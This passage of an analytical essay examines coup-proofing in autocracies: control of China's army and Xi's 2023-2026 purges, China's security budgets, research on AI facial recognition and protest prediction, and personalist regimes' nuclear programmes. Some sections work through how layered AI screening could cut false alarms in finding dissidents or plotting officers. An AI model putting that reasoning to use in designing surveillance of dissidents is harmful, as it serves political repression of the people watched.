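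In the model, a new ruler would inherit the same war. That may be wrong for Iran, because the United States might offer a new ruler better terms. Ratcliffe was asked whether there was anyone in Tehran to talk to, and he replied that there were Guards generals. If enough of those generals believed that removing Mojtaba would end the blockade, the war would no longer protect him and would give them a reason to depose him.

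## China's army: rotation, political officers and purges

China's Communists founded their own army in 1927, 22 years before they founded a state. Unlike Iran's revolutionaries, who distrusted the army they inherited and built a second one to offset it, they had no old regime's officers to guard against. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) still belongs to the Communist Party. Mattingly (2022) writes in *How the Party Commands the Gun* that PLA officers have never attempted a coup to bring down the regime but have helped decide who leads it. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping used his support in the army to push aside Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng.

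Xi Jinping, who has led the party since 2012, has no visible rival. Yet since 2023 he has removed most of China's top generals, including many he had promoted himself.

### The party's controls

The Central Military Commission, a party body, appoints senior officers and controls where troops go. Mattingly notes that its chairman has consistently been China's most powerful politician, even when someone else led the party. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 but kept the commission for almost two more years, which weakened his successor, Hu Jintao. Under both men, the generals who served as vice chairmen made most of the important military decisions. Wuthnow (2026) writes in *The Danger in the Middle* that Xi has insisted that the chairman makes them.

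From regional headquarters down to individual units, each commander works beside a political commissar of similar rank, who monitors loyalty and runs political education. Both sit on the unit's party committee, which is supposed to make major decisions collectively. A commander who wanted to march on Beijing would therefore have to recruit or remove his commissar, and either step could expose the plot.

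Civilian leaders and officers also get to know each other on provincial committees. As governor of Fujian in 2000, Xi promised to spare the province's defence forces from cuts while the provincial government planned to halve its own workforce. He later ran neighbouring Zhejiang, where he regularly met the leaders of the military region. Soon after he became chairman of the commission, he promoted six officers to full general, two of them from that group.

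Rotation keeps commanders from building a power base in one region. In December 1973 Mao made eight regional commanders swap posts, which some had held for more than a decade. In 2016 Xi replaced the old military regions with five theatre commands, and officers now move between them. Yang Zhibin, who took over the Eastern Theatre, opposite Taiwan, in December 2025, had been a deputy commander in three theatres. Such moves may also make officers more capable, whereas constant rotation mostly disrupted Saddam Hussein's army.

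Rotation can also spread a network instead of breaking it up. General He Weidong commanded the Eastern Theatre from 2019 to 2022, and seven of his close associates there later lost their posts. By then, four of the seven had moved to the navy's headquarters, the Southern Theatre's navy, the national operations centre and the armed police.

Discipline inspectors, who answer to the commission, investigate corruption and disloyalty. The army also has its own prosecutors, courts and auditors. All of them belong to the armed forces, and Xi is the only civilian who oversees them. *Why Xi Jinping Doesn't Trust His Own Military* (Wuthnow, 2023) describes this as a bargain in which the party lets the army run its own affairs and the army stays out of politics. The drawback is that nobody outside the army checks for corruption.

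The People's Armed Police, a separate force of about half a million, guards important sites and deals with riots. The party can use it to suppress most protests instead of calling in the army, as Deng did in 1989, and owing the generals a favour. Since 2018 it has answered only to the Central Military Commission. The army has about a million ground troops, so the two forces would score 1.8 on the index of divided ground forces, a little higher than Iran. But that score overstates the division, because the commission commands both forces and the armed police lack the heavy weapons to fight the army on equal terms.

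### Able officers or loyal ones

Egorov and Sonin make their case for mediocre deputies in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the loyalty-competence trade-off in autocracies. In the model, a deputy who learns of a plot must either defend the ruler or help the plotter.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows when an able deputy is dangerous. Suppose the deputy gets 1 if he stays loyal and the ruler survives. A plotter offers him 1.5 for his help, but the deputy gets nothing if the plot fails. With his help, a strong plotter succeeds 80% of the time and a weak one 20%. Half of all plotters are strong.

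An able deputy can tell strong plotters from weak ones. Helping a strong plotter is worth 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to him, so he betrays the ruler. Helping a weak one is worth only 0.3, so he stays loyal and defeats the plot. A mediocre deputy has to go by the average, which makes betrayal worth 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If he is also worse at his job, so that 10% of plots succeed despite his loyalty, staying loyal is still worth 0.9 to him, and he never betrays the ruler. The ruler then loses power in 40% of plots with the able deputy and in 10% with the mediocre one.

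The result changes if strong plotters are rare. If a share *q* of plotters are strong, the ruler loses his position through the able deputy's betrayal in 0.8*q* of all plots. This is below 10% when *q* is below 12.5%, and the able deputy is then the safer choice. Rulers can therefore appoint able deputies when they are secure, but do better with mediocre ones when they are vulnerable. In this example, a ruler could also keep the able deputy loyal by paying him more than 1.2. But Egorov and Sonin point out that the deputy cannot be sure the ruler will pay once the danger has passed.

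Mattingly tested how China's leaders make this choice, using the careers of 1,231 senior officers. The main analysis covers 674 who held at least a deputy regional command, or an equivalent post, between 1978 and 2019. An officer had a tie to a leader if he had served in a military region or district while that leader held a party or defence post there. Mattingly measured competence by training and combat experience, because outsiders cannot see how officers perform in exercises. The table gives the share of officers who became full members of the party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 people.

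| Background | Officers without it | Officers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to a top leader | 21% | 41% |
| College or military academy | 16% | 29% |
| Combat since 1949 | 19% | 50% |

When Mattingly controlled for age, decade and other differences, the gaps shrank to 15, 9 and 24 percentage points. China's leaders seem to have wanted both loyalty and competence. Together, these factors explain only about 17% of the variation in who joined the committee, so most of the choice depended on things the data do not cover.

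Mattingly then compared periods of danger with quieter ones. Leaders faced serious threats at home around the party congresses of 1987, when students were protesting and the leadership was divided, and 2012, when the politician Bo Xilai was campaigning openly for power. In those periods, 39% of the generals on the Central Committee had a tie to a top leader, compared with 21% at other times. The main foreign threat came in the late 1990s, when tension over Taiwan brought China close to war with the United States. In that period, 23% of the generals on the committee had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6% at other times.

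Only three congresses fall in the threatening periods, so other explanations are possible. Xi took over in 2012, and a new leader tends to promote people he knows. The officers in the data became deputies at an average age of 55, which a man who was 37 when China invaded Vietnam in 1979 would have reached in 1997. The late 1990s may therefore have had unusually many veterans ready for promotion. Mattingly partly answers this by showing that, among eligible officers, combat experience also improved the chances of promotion more in that period than in others.

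Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced the main results from Mattingly's data. But when they used other measures of domestic threat, the results changed greatly and sometimes reversed. The findings on foreign threats held up better, though they also varied in size. Mattingly (2024), in *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, accepted that threats are hard to measure, but questioned the quality of the alternative data and argued that identifying a threat requires knowledge of the country. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that leaders reward both personal ties and experience, but much weaker evidence that they favour loyalty more when they feel threatened at home.

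### The purges of 2023 to 2026

Xi's first purge of the army lasted from 2012 to 2015. An official list named 31 current or former generals, most of them lower-ranking and in regional or academic posts. The second began in July 2023, when he removed the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. In June 2024 Xi told senior officers to widen the investigations, and the party expelled two former defence ministers, Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe, for taking bribes. China has since given both men death sentences with a reprieve. In October 2025 the party expelled nine more officers.

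On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff. Zhang's father had been a close friend of Xi's father. The two generals lost their seats on China's main military body in late August, according to AFP's *China removes high-ranking officers Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli from key military body* (2026). On 21 September the Politburo, the party's top governing body, expelled them from the party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists charges including forming cliques, disloyalty and taking huge bribes to arrange promotions. Their cases went to military prosecutors.

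The Central Committee confirmed the earlier purges at a four-day meeting that ended on 29 October. It also promoted Zhang Shengmin, who had led the investigations, to the Politburo. By then Zhang and Xi were the only members left on the Central Military Commission, according to *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026). The commission had started its term in 2022 with Xi and six officers.

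| Officer | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Expelled September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expelled October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Removed 2023, expelled June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Expelled September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Removed 2024, expelled October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

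In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals across the armed forces, including the commission, whom Xi had officially purged between 2022 and February 2026. Another 65 were missing or possibly purged. Together, the two groups included 41 of the 47 officers who had held the rank of full general since 2022. The evidence for the 65 uncertain cases is mostly that the officers missed meetings they should have attended. One theatre commander disappeared and later returned, so the true total may be lower.

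### Four explanations

The official explanation for the purges is corruption, and the corruption is probably real. Lin and colleagues describe procurement problems in the Rocket Force that go back to its creation in 2015. But corruption does not fully explain why Xi chose these officers, or why he acted when he did. If many generals paid for their promotions, inspectors could have brought charges against almost any of them.

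Another explanation for the purges is a factional fight between He Weidong and Miao Hua on one side and Zhang Youxia on the other. Wuthnow (2026) checked this in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* against the careers of 43 officers whom a Pentagon report listed as purged between 2023 and December 2025. Eighteen had served with He or in the same region at the same time, and ten had a similar link to Miao. But most had no link to either man, and the commissar who had worked beside He in the Eastern Theatre until 2022 was not purged. Mattingly also finds, in *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, that personal networks have mattered much less for promotion under Xi.

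The scholar Guoguang Wu argues that Xi keeps purging to stop anyone from becoming a threat, much as Stalin did. Wuthnow thinks this explanation fits Zhang Youxia best. After He Weidong fell, Zhang and Liu Zhenli were the only commission members with experience of commanding operations, and Zhang also had a famous revolutionary father. The charges against the two men were political as well as financial. The army's newspaper accused them of undermining Xi's authority as chairman. *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes a description of the clique-forming charge as "unprecedented". Even if the party invented such charges to justify removing them, the charges would show what it wanted other generals to fear.

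Wuthnow's preferred explanation for the purges is that Xi wants an army ready for war. He has told it to be able to win a decisive victory over Taiwan by 2027, the army's centenary. The purge began with the missile force that would have to deter the United States, and 13 of the first 15 officers removed came from that force or from weapons procurement. Of the next 25, who were removed after Xi's speech in June 2024, 21 came from elsewhere and 16 were operational commanders. In 2025 inspectors were also looking for training that did not resemble real combat. He Weidong's associates may have been purged because they had all prepared the same theatre for war and misreported its condition, rather than because they belonged to a faction.

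This explanation depends on what the army is for. A RAND paper (2025) argues that China's army exists mainly to keep the party in power. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argues the opposite, based on the army's own publications and activities, though it concludes that the army has not yet reached its goals for 2027.

Wuthnow's careful analysis can't separate the explanations very well. Every senior commander is responsible for readiness, so removing almost any of them would fit an explanation based on readiness. Career records also don't show friendships or private deals. Wuthnow notes that hundreds of generals and admirals kept their posts, which suggests that inspectors were selective. But if nearly all the full generals have gone, as the broader count suggests, comparing their careers can reveal little about why Xi picked particular ones.

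The motives for the purges probably changed over time. The first removals look like a response to corruption in the missile force, which would alarm any leader preparing for war. Zhang's fall is harder to explain unless Xi had some fear of his influence.

### Is the army weaker?

In February 2026 confirmed officers held only 11 of 52 key posts, according to Lin and colleagues. Acting officers held 23, another 12 appeared vacant, and no information was available on the rest. By August several newly promoted full generals had taken over important commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many others, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The security scholar James Char, quoted in The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), does not expect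 Xi to fill the Central Military Commission before the party congress in late 2027.

Routine operations have continued, and China's military activity around Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea increased overall in 2025. Its larger exercises show signs of trouble. In 2024 China launched major exercises within three or four days of Taiwanese actions it objected to. In 2025 it took 19 days to respond in April and 12 in December. The April exercise was also hastily organised, and the Eastern Theatre announced its name only on the second day. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and none of the six involved several services working together.

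Lin and colleagues link these changes to the removal of the officers who would have planned the exercises. This is plausible, and the December exercise, held after Yang took over the Eastern Theatre, went more smoothly. But the comparison covers only four exercises around Taiwan, and diplomacy could also have affected their timing. Russia's war may have left it less time for joint exercises. The evidence suggests some disruption to complex operations, but it cannot show how the army would perform in a war.

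Wuthnow expects the damage to be temporary. The new commanders are often better educated than their predecessors and have more experience working with other services. They also owe their positions to Xi and have less power to argue with him. Wuthnow therefore thinks the danger of a war over Taiwan will be greatest in the late 2020s and early 2030s, when the army has recovered but its generals may be afraid to give Xi bad news. Saddam's generals had the same fear, which left him badly misinformed about his own forces.

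### Purging without a visible rival

Xi's timing fits Sudduth's finding that rulers purge when officers are too weak to respond. In his first wave of purges, Xi mostly spared serving commanders of the highest rank. Wuthnow suggests that Xi may have lacked the power to remove them or needed their support for his reforms. Xi purged commanders of that rank a decade later, when he was much stronger, and Engelsberg Ideas' *China's century of purges* finds no sign that the army resisted.

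That explains why Xi could purge, but not why he wanted to. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler with few strong rivals can safely keep able subordinates. Xi instead removed Zhang and Liu, both combat veterans, while preparing for a possible war. Mattingly's theory also suggests that a leader in Xi's position would value combat experience, unless he saw a more serious threat at home.

Xi may have seen such a threat in Zhang himself. An able deputy can try to take the ruler's job without waiting for a plotter to approach him. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model that includes this possibility. A purge can also make the surviving generals look more dangerous. Zhang became more prominent when He fell, even if Zhang had done nothing new. A ruler who always fears the strongest remaining general could keep purging long after outsiders see no rivals left.

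The succession gives Xi another reason. He is widely expected to begin a fourth term as party leader in 2027, and he will eventually have to choose a successor or risk a struggle over the post. Generals with their own followers could interfere in that choice, as the army did after Mao's death.

A simpler possibility is that Xi cannot tell which officers he can trust. Lin and colleagues found that 32 of the 35 officers he had promoted to full general since 2020 appeared to have come under investigation. Miao Hua's department helped vet promotions, so his fall cast doubt on many officers he had approved. Xi has also removed leaders of the military courts and of the commission supervising legal affairs. Even the discipline inspectors have lost two leaders by Lin and colleagues' broad count, although another, Zhang Shengmin, has been promoted.

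If Xi purges officers because he can't tell which are corrupt or disloyal, better monitoring with AI could let him remove fewer of them. If he purges because any capable general might one day replace him, better monitoring would not make the generals less capable, and he might keep purging until he no longer needed them.

Zhang Shengmin is less dangerous than a guard commander because his inspectors do not command brigades. But Xi now relies heavily on them to find out what is wrong with the army, and they have an interest in reporting that their purge has worked.

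## China's internal security spending and AI surveillance

Xi has inspectors who monitor the army, but China's apparatus for monitoring the rest of the population is much larger. In 2025 China's central and local governments together planned to spend 1.545 trillion yuan (about $215 billion) on public security, according to Zhu (2025). That was about 5% of all planned government spending and equal to roughly a third of the education budget. Some of the money buys AI, including systems that recognise faces in camera footage.

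### Police spending and defence

China's official spending on public security overtook defence spending around 2010, and commentators often took this as a sign that the party feared its own people more than foreign armies. Defence is ahead again in the latest official figures, by a margin that depends on which budget is used. The central government's figures come from the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), and the table gives all amounts in billions of yuan.

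| Budget | Public security | Defence | Public security as a share of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government, 2025 actual | 244 | 1,785 | 14% |
| Central government, 2026 plan | 258 | 1,910 | 14% |
| All levels of government, 2025 plan | 1,545 | about 1,812 | 85% |

(Zhu's total combines defence with diplomacy, so the last row leaves out the central government's diplomacy budget of about 65 billion yuan.)

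Local governments pay for about 84% of China's public security, while defence spending comes mostly from the central government, according to MERICS's *China’s 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026). The central budget alone, in which defence gets seven times as much as public security, therefore overstates the gap between them. Defence spending rose by almost half between 2019 and 2025, while total government spending rose by 20%. In the central budget for 2026, defence grows by 7% and public security by 5.9%.

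The official defence and public security totals are both incomplete. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* (2025) reports that leading outside estimates put China's real military spending 30 to 40% above the official figure. On those estimates, public security spending is 61 to 66% of defence spending. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) points out that censorship spans the public and private sectors and now relies on powerful AI. Internet companies therefore presumably bear part of the cost, which the public security budget would not include. That budget does include courts and ordinary policing, which every country pays for. The People's Armed Police could reasonably be counted under either public security or defence, since it deals with riots but answers to the Central Military Commission.

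Local accounts do little to clarify this. The Xinjiang Public Security Department's published accounts for 2025, *2025年度部门决算公开说明*, give a total of 1.58 billion yuan, but the department withholds its functions and structure.

Sheena Chestnut Greitens argued in 2017 that China's internal security spending was less exceptional than a comparison with defence spending suggested, partly because it was low per head by international standards. Planned spending for 2025 is about 1,100 yuan ($150) per resident. This is a modest sum, although it buys more policing than it would in a rich country because wages are lower.

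The comparison between China's internal security and defence spending is weak evidence of whom the party fears most. A country with quiet borders and a small army could spend more on internal security than on defence even if most of the money went to ordinary policing. The totals also do not separate spending on watching officials and officers from spending on watching everyone else. And if AI makes surveillance cheaper, a government could gain more control over its population without increasing its security budget.

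### Protests and purchases of facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on what this spending achieves. It examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the companies that win the contracts become more innovative.

Researchers took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They then searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition companies, and found 28,023 for public security. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

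Chinese media are censored, so the event data could be misleading. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest. They also found very similar levels of unrest in Radio Free Asia reports. The effects were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When a prefecture (an administrative area between a province and a county) had one standard deviation more unrest, or about 18 extra events, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. That was roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, jumped in the following quarter and then fell back, so the police seem to have been reacting to events. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

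Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument, a variable that changes the amount of unrest but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. A thunderstorm, for example, can keep would-be protesters at home. The researchers started with 18 weather measurements and a record of whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, then used a statistical procedure called LASSO to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest.

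This method nearly doubled the estimated effect on purchases, to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But that estimate depends on how the procedure randomly divides the data. Across 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simpler result. It is safer to conclude that unrest does cause purchases, and that the effect is probably nearer to 0.2 than to 0.4 standard deviations.

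### Does the technology reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that favours protest has less effect in places where the police already own more facial recognition technology. Simply comparing prefectures with and without the technology would be misleading, because police buy it where there is trouble.

Police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation of protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had also built up their stock of cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that being able to identify the people in the footage matters.

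AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on the response to the weather, and neither did earlier unrest in the same place. These results make it less likely that the police AI was merely a sign of a competent local government or of a population frightened by a previous crackdown.

The main estimate is barely strong enough to be convincing, since it is significant at the 10% level in the basic version and at the 5% level with a control for population. It also covers only the effect of a particular shock, and total unrest may behave differently. In the version that uses cameras, prefectures with more cameras had more unrest in average weather, perhaps because police install them where they expect trouble.

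The purchases also changed police hiring. A year after a department bought facial recognition, it was hiring fewer officers and putting more of its recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol. An autocrat might welcome this for more than the savings, since a smaller force has fewer people who might refuse orders.

But city-level police made most of these decisions. The main analysis leaves out national-level unrest and contracts signed by the central and provincial governments, although in Xinjiang, for example, the provincial government issued almost 40% of the public security contracts. Local officials have their own reasons to buy such systems, because their superiors judge them partly on whether they keep order. So the study shows that local governments respond to unrest with technology, and that the technology probably helps them. It cannot show what Xi or the Politburo would do with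 much stronger AI, and it contains no evidence about coups.

Beraja and colleagues say explicitly that they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

### The benefit to AI companies

A government that buys AI for political control may also speed up AI development. Beraja and colleagues compared companies before and after their first contract with police in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

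Police contracts seem to matter more than government business in general. Companies that won them produced about four to ten more products than companies with contracts from other agencies in places with similar unrest, though one of the six estimates was not statistically significant. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that access to police data helps, because a company can use what it learns from millions of faces in products for shops and banks. They found no sign that the gains came at the expense of other facial recognition companies.

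Beraja and colleagues counted software releases, which does not measure how original the software was, and they concede that most of these products were small inventions. They also looked only at facial recognition, so they could not tell whether police demand drew engineers away from other kinds of AI. Still, the result matters for forecasts about autocrats and AI, because a ruler does not have to choose between control and progress if spending on control also helps fund progress.

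### Ten threats among a million people

Police can use facial recognition to identify who was at a protest, but predicting who will cause trouble is much harder. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that every prediction system needs a threshold above which it labels someone a risk. A high threshold misses more real opponents, but a low one catches many innocent people, whose treatment creates new grievances.

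The problem is worst when real threats are rare. Suppose a system flags 99% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine it scanning a million people, ten of whom are threats. It will probably flag all ten, but also about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes two days to check, one investigator would need about 90 years of work to check them all. Scanning all of China's 1.4 billion people would produce about 14 million false alarms.

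In general, if a share *p* of the people are threats, the system catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)].

Raising the threshold would only partly help. If the system then flagged only 0.1% of innocent people but caught just seven of the ten threats, the police would still have 1,000 innocent people on their list, and three opponents would be free to act.

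Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe how dissidents and local officials make the predictions less reliable. Dissidents learn which words and movements attract attention and avoid them. Local officials hide incidents when they have to report stability and exaggerate them when they have to show vigilance. The police can therefore end up with precise but largely uninformative numbers.

Their main example is the health code that China used during the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. Some people had to quarantine without being told why. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about frozen bank accounts. That November, protests against the Covid rules spread across the country, and in December the government abruptly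 relaxed the rules.

Henan is good evidence that officials will misuse a system like this. The wider protests are weaker evidence about prediction errors, because officials used the health code to enforce lockdowns, which would have angered people even if every code had been correct.

Anastasopoulos and Lian disagree with Beraja and colleagues less than it seems, because they accept that AI works well when it identifies known people, filters predictable content or sorts leads for human investigators. Much police use of facial recognition is of this kind. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's cameras helped police find Nikolay Glukhin after he had held a one-man demonstration, which did not require predicting that he would protest.

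People may also stay at home because they believe the system works better than it does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a bluff, which fails once people see the system making obvious mistakes. Some of the reduction in unrest that Beraja and colleagues measured could come from this belief. If so, that part of the reduction might fade as people learn what the cameras can't do.

### Fear spoils the data

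The political scientist Eddie Yang identifies another limit in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). An AI censorship system learns from what people have written, but under severe repression people stop writing what they think, so the system sees few examples of the opinions it is supposed to catch. Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Using an experiment and data on censorship in China, he found that AI censors less accurately where there has already been more censorship and repression. Accuracy falls furthest in a crisis, when people suddenly say what they think, and more data does not easily solve the problem.

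This is a serious weakness, because a ruler needs the system most during a crisis. It affects facial recognition much less, since a frightened person who hides his opinions can still be identified by his face. Repression may therefore leave a government able to identify protesters after the event but poorly informed about how many people would like to join them.

### Someone still has to make the arrest

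Even after AI surveillance identifies a protester, the state has to remove him from the street. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on people to use force, and that these people can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's regime, for example, needed armed men to put down the uprising of January 2026.

AI can reduce the number of people a ruler depends on at an earlier stage. Truex suggests in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that AI could do some of the work of human watchers, whose interests may differ from the government's. Software with direct access to the raw records would not have the motives that led Syria's rival agencies to mislead each other. This is compatible with Lian's argument, because a ruler might replace most of his informers and still need soldiers.

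*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that AI helps autocracies more than democracies. This scepticism seems right for current systems. Facial recognition gives local police a real but limited advantage, and AI still predicts political behaviour poorly.

### Would much better AI remove these limits?

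Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the trade-off, because no amount of computing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. This is true but not very reassuring, because to ease the trade-off, AI would only need to make false alarms about as rare as real threats. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000, the scan of a million people would produce ten false alarms alongside the ten real threats.

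A government could also reduce false alarms by checking each alarm again. Suppose AI agents read the messages, bank records and travel history of the roughly 10,000 people on the first list, and are also 99% accurate. About 100 innocent people would remain on the list, along with nearly all the real threats. A third check would leave about one innocent person. This works only if the checks make different mistakes, and a journalist who often meets dissidents may look suspicious every time. But the government would no longer be limited by investigators' time, which makes the first list unmanageable today.

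The damage from a false alarm also depends on how the government responds. Arresting everyone on the list will anger 10,000 families, but most of the people on it will never know if the government quietly watches them for a month instead.

The other objections vary in strength. Dissidents adapt to surveillance because they can learn how it works, and capable AI could help them too, but decisive AI would by definition be far ahead of anything they had. Yang's problem may shrink if AI can learn about dissent from history, freer countries and private behaviour instead of relying on censored posts. It would not disappear, because some people do not know whether they would join a protest until they see a crowd. Local officials would find it harder to falsify information if AI could check their reports against camera footage and payment records, but local people would still have to maintain the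 cameras.

Lian's objection is the most durable of these, because better prediction does not make soldiers obey. It would stop applying only if machines could replace the people who carry out orders.

### Watching officers instead of citizens

Prediction is much easier in a small group with a higher share of threats. Suppose a ruler uses the same 99% accurate system on 2,000 senior officers, 20 of whom are plotting against him.

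| Group | Real threats caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million residents, 10 threats | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 officers, 20 plotters | about 20 | about 20 | 50% |
| 2,000 officers, 2 plotters | about 2 | about 20 | 9% |

One investigator could check all 40 alarms in the second row in 80 working days, so the list is short enough to be useful even with only two plotters. Armies are also the kind of controlled setting in which Anastasopoulos and Lian expect AI to work well, because the ruler already knows who the officers are and can control their phones and record their movements.

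The ruler also does not need to catch every plotter, because a coup requires several people to work together and finding one of them may expose the rest. Suppose he sets the threshold so high that the system flags only 10% of plotters and 0.1% of innocent officers. It would flag about two innocent officers and still have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one of the 20 plotters, provided that each is equally likely to slip up and one man's caution does not protect the others. Catching one protester in 20, by contrast, does little to stop a demonstration.

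AI monitoring would also make recruitment riskier, as informers do, even if no officer reported the plotters.

The 99% figure is the weakest assumption here. Real coup plots are so rare that a system would have few examples to learn from, and officers know more than most citizens about avoiding surveillance, for example by leaving their phones at home and talking on a walk. If the ruler ran the scan every month and the errors were random, about 225 of the 1,980 innocent officers would also come under suspicion at least once in a year. Wrongly suspecting an officer does the ruler more harm than wrongly suspecting an ordinary citizen, because the ruler may lose an able commander or provoke someone who still has troops.

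China has already built a system for watching officials, though its purpose was to find corruption. Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post in 2019 that the system, called Zero Trust, had searched government databases for signs such as unusual property transfers and had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012. About 30 counties and cities were testing it. Some had switched it off, and one researcher suggested that officials there were uncomfortable with the technology.

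Surveillance does little to control officials who can switch it off, but a national leader could overrule them. A bigger problem with using such a system against coups is that a plot may consist of a few conversations, whereas bribes leave records, so the system would probably be better at finding generals who had bought their promotions than generals who wanted to replace Xi. Evidence of bribery would still help a ruler who wanted a reason to remove a general.

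An official running the system who could add a rival's name to the list, or delete a friend's, would have the kind of power that the Henan officials used against bank depositors. As with any secret police, the ruler would have to choose between one agency that could hide a plot and several that work against each other.

Officers who know that AI is watching them may avoid each other, as Saddam's generals did, and then fight badly together. A very accurate system might have the opposite effect, because innocent officers could talk freely if they trusted it to distinguish an argument about tactics from a conspiracy. They would also have to trust the ruler, who might not want his generals to be friends.

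## Nuclear weapons: how autocrats used an earlier decisive technology

Facial recognition has given China's police a modest advantage over people they already controlled. Decisive AI would be a much larger change. Its nearest precedent is the atomic bomb, which several autocrats tried to build and a few obtained. Their programmes show whom a ruler trusts with an overwhelming weapon, and whether he wants it for use against enemies abroad or at home.

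### Why personal rulers want the bomb

Earlier statistical studies found that autocracies were about as likely as democracies to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argue that these studies overlooked a large difference among autocracies. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader dominates the state, and neither the party nor the army can restrain him. Way and Weeks find that such regimes are substantially more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons.

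Way and Weeks explain this partly by the guardianship dilemma. A personalist ruler is a tempting target for foreign intervention, but he fears that an army strong enough to deter it could also overthrow him. A bomb avoids this problem because the scientists who build it do not command troops. It also makes foreign governments wary of undermining the regime, since a rogue faction or terrorists might get hold of the weapons if it collapsed. Such a ruler also has few colleagues who can object to the cost or to sanctions. Way and Weeks add vanity as a motive, citing psychological studies of tyrants who saw national achievements as proof of their own greatness.

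A 2012 draft of the article tests the argument on data from 1946 to 2009. It measures personal rule mainly with eight questions about each regime. Several concern coup-proofing, such as whether the leader created forces loyal to himself and whether dissenting officers were killed, jailed or exiled. The draft classifies Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers, but not Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin.

Scholars disagree about which countries had a serious nuclear programme, and when. Way and Weeks therefore used two lists of dates, one by Singh and Way and one by Jo and Gartzke. The table shows the share of time each kind of regime spent pursuing the bomb.

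| List of dates | Personalist regimes | All other regimes | Odds ratio with controls | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way | 7% of years | 2.1% of years | 4.95 | 17 |
| Jo and Gartzke | 5.4% of years | 2.7% of years | 6.11 | 15 |

The odds ratios adjust for military resources, income, the number of neighbouring states and the time a country had gone without a programme. They exclude countries with very small economies.

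These ratios probably overstate how much keener personalist rulers are to get nuclear weapons, because some of their programmes went on for years without success. Libya, for example, pursued the bomb from 1970 to 2003 by Singh and Way's dates. So Way and Weeks also ran a test that counted only the start of each programme. In its simplest version, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as any other to start a programme in a given year. This figure is more useful, but it is based on 17 programme starts, and in some versions of the test the result is significant only at the 10% level.

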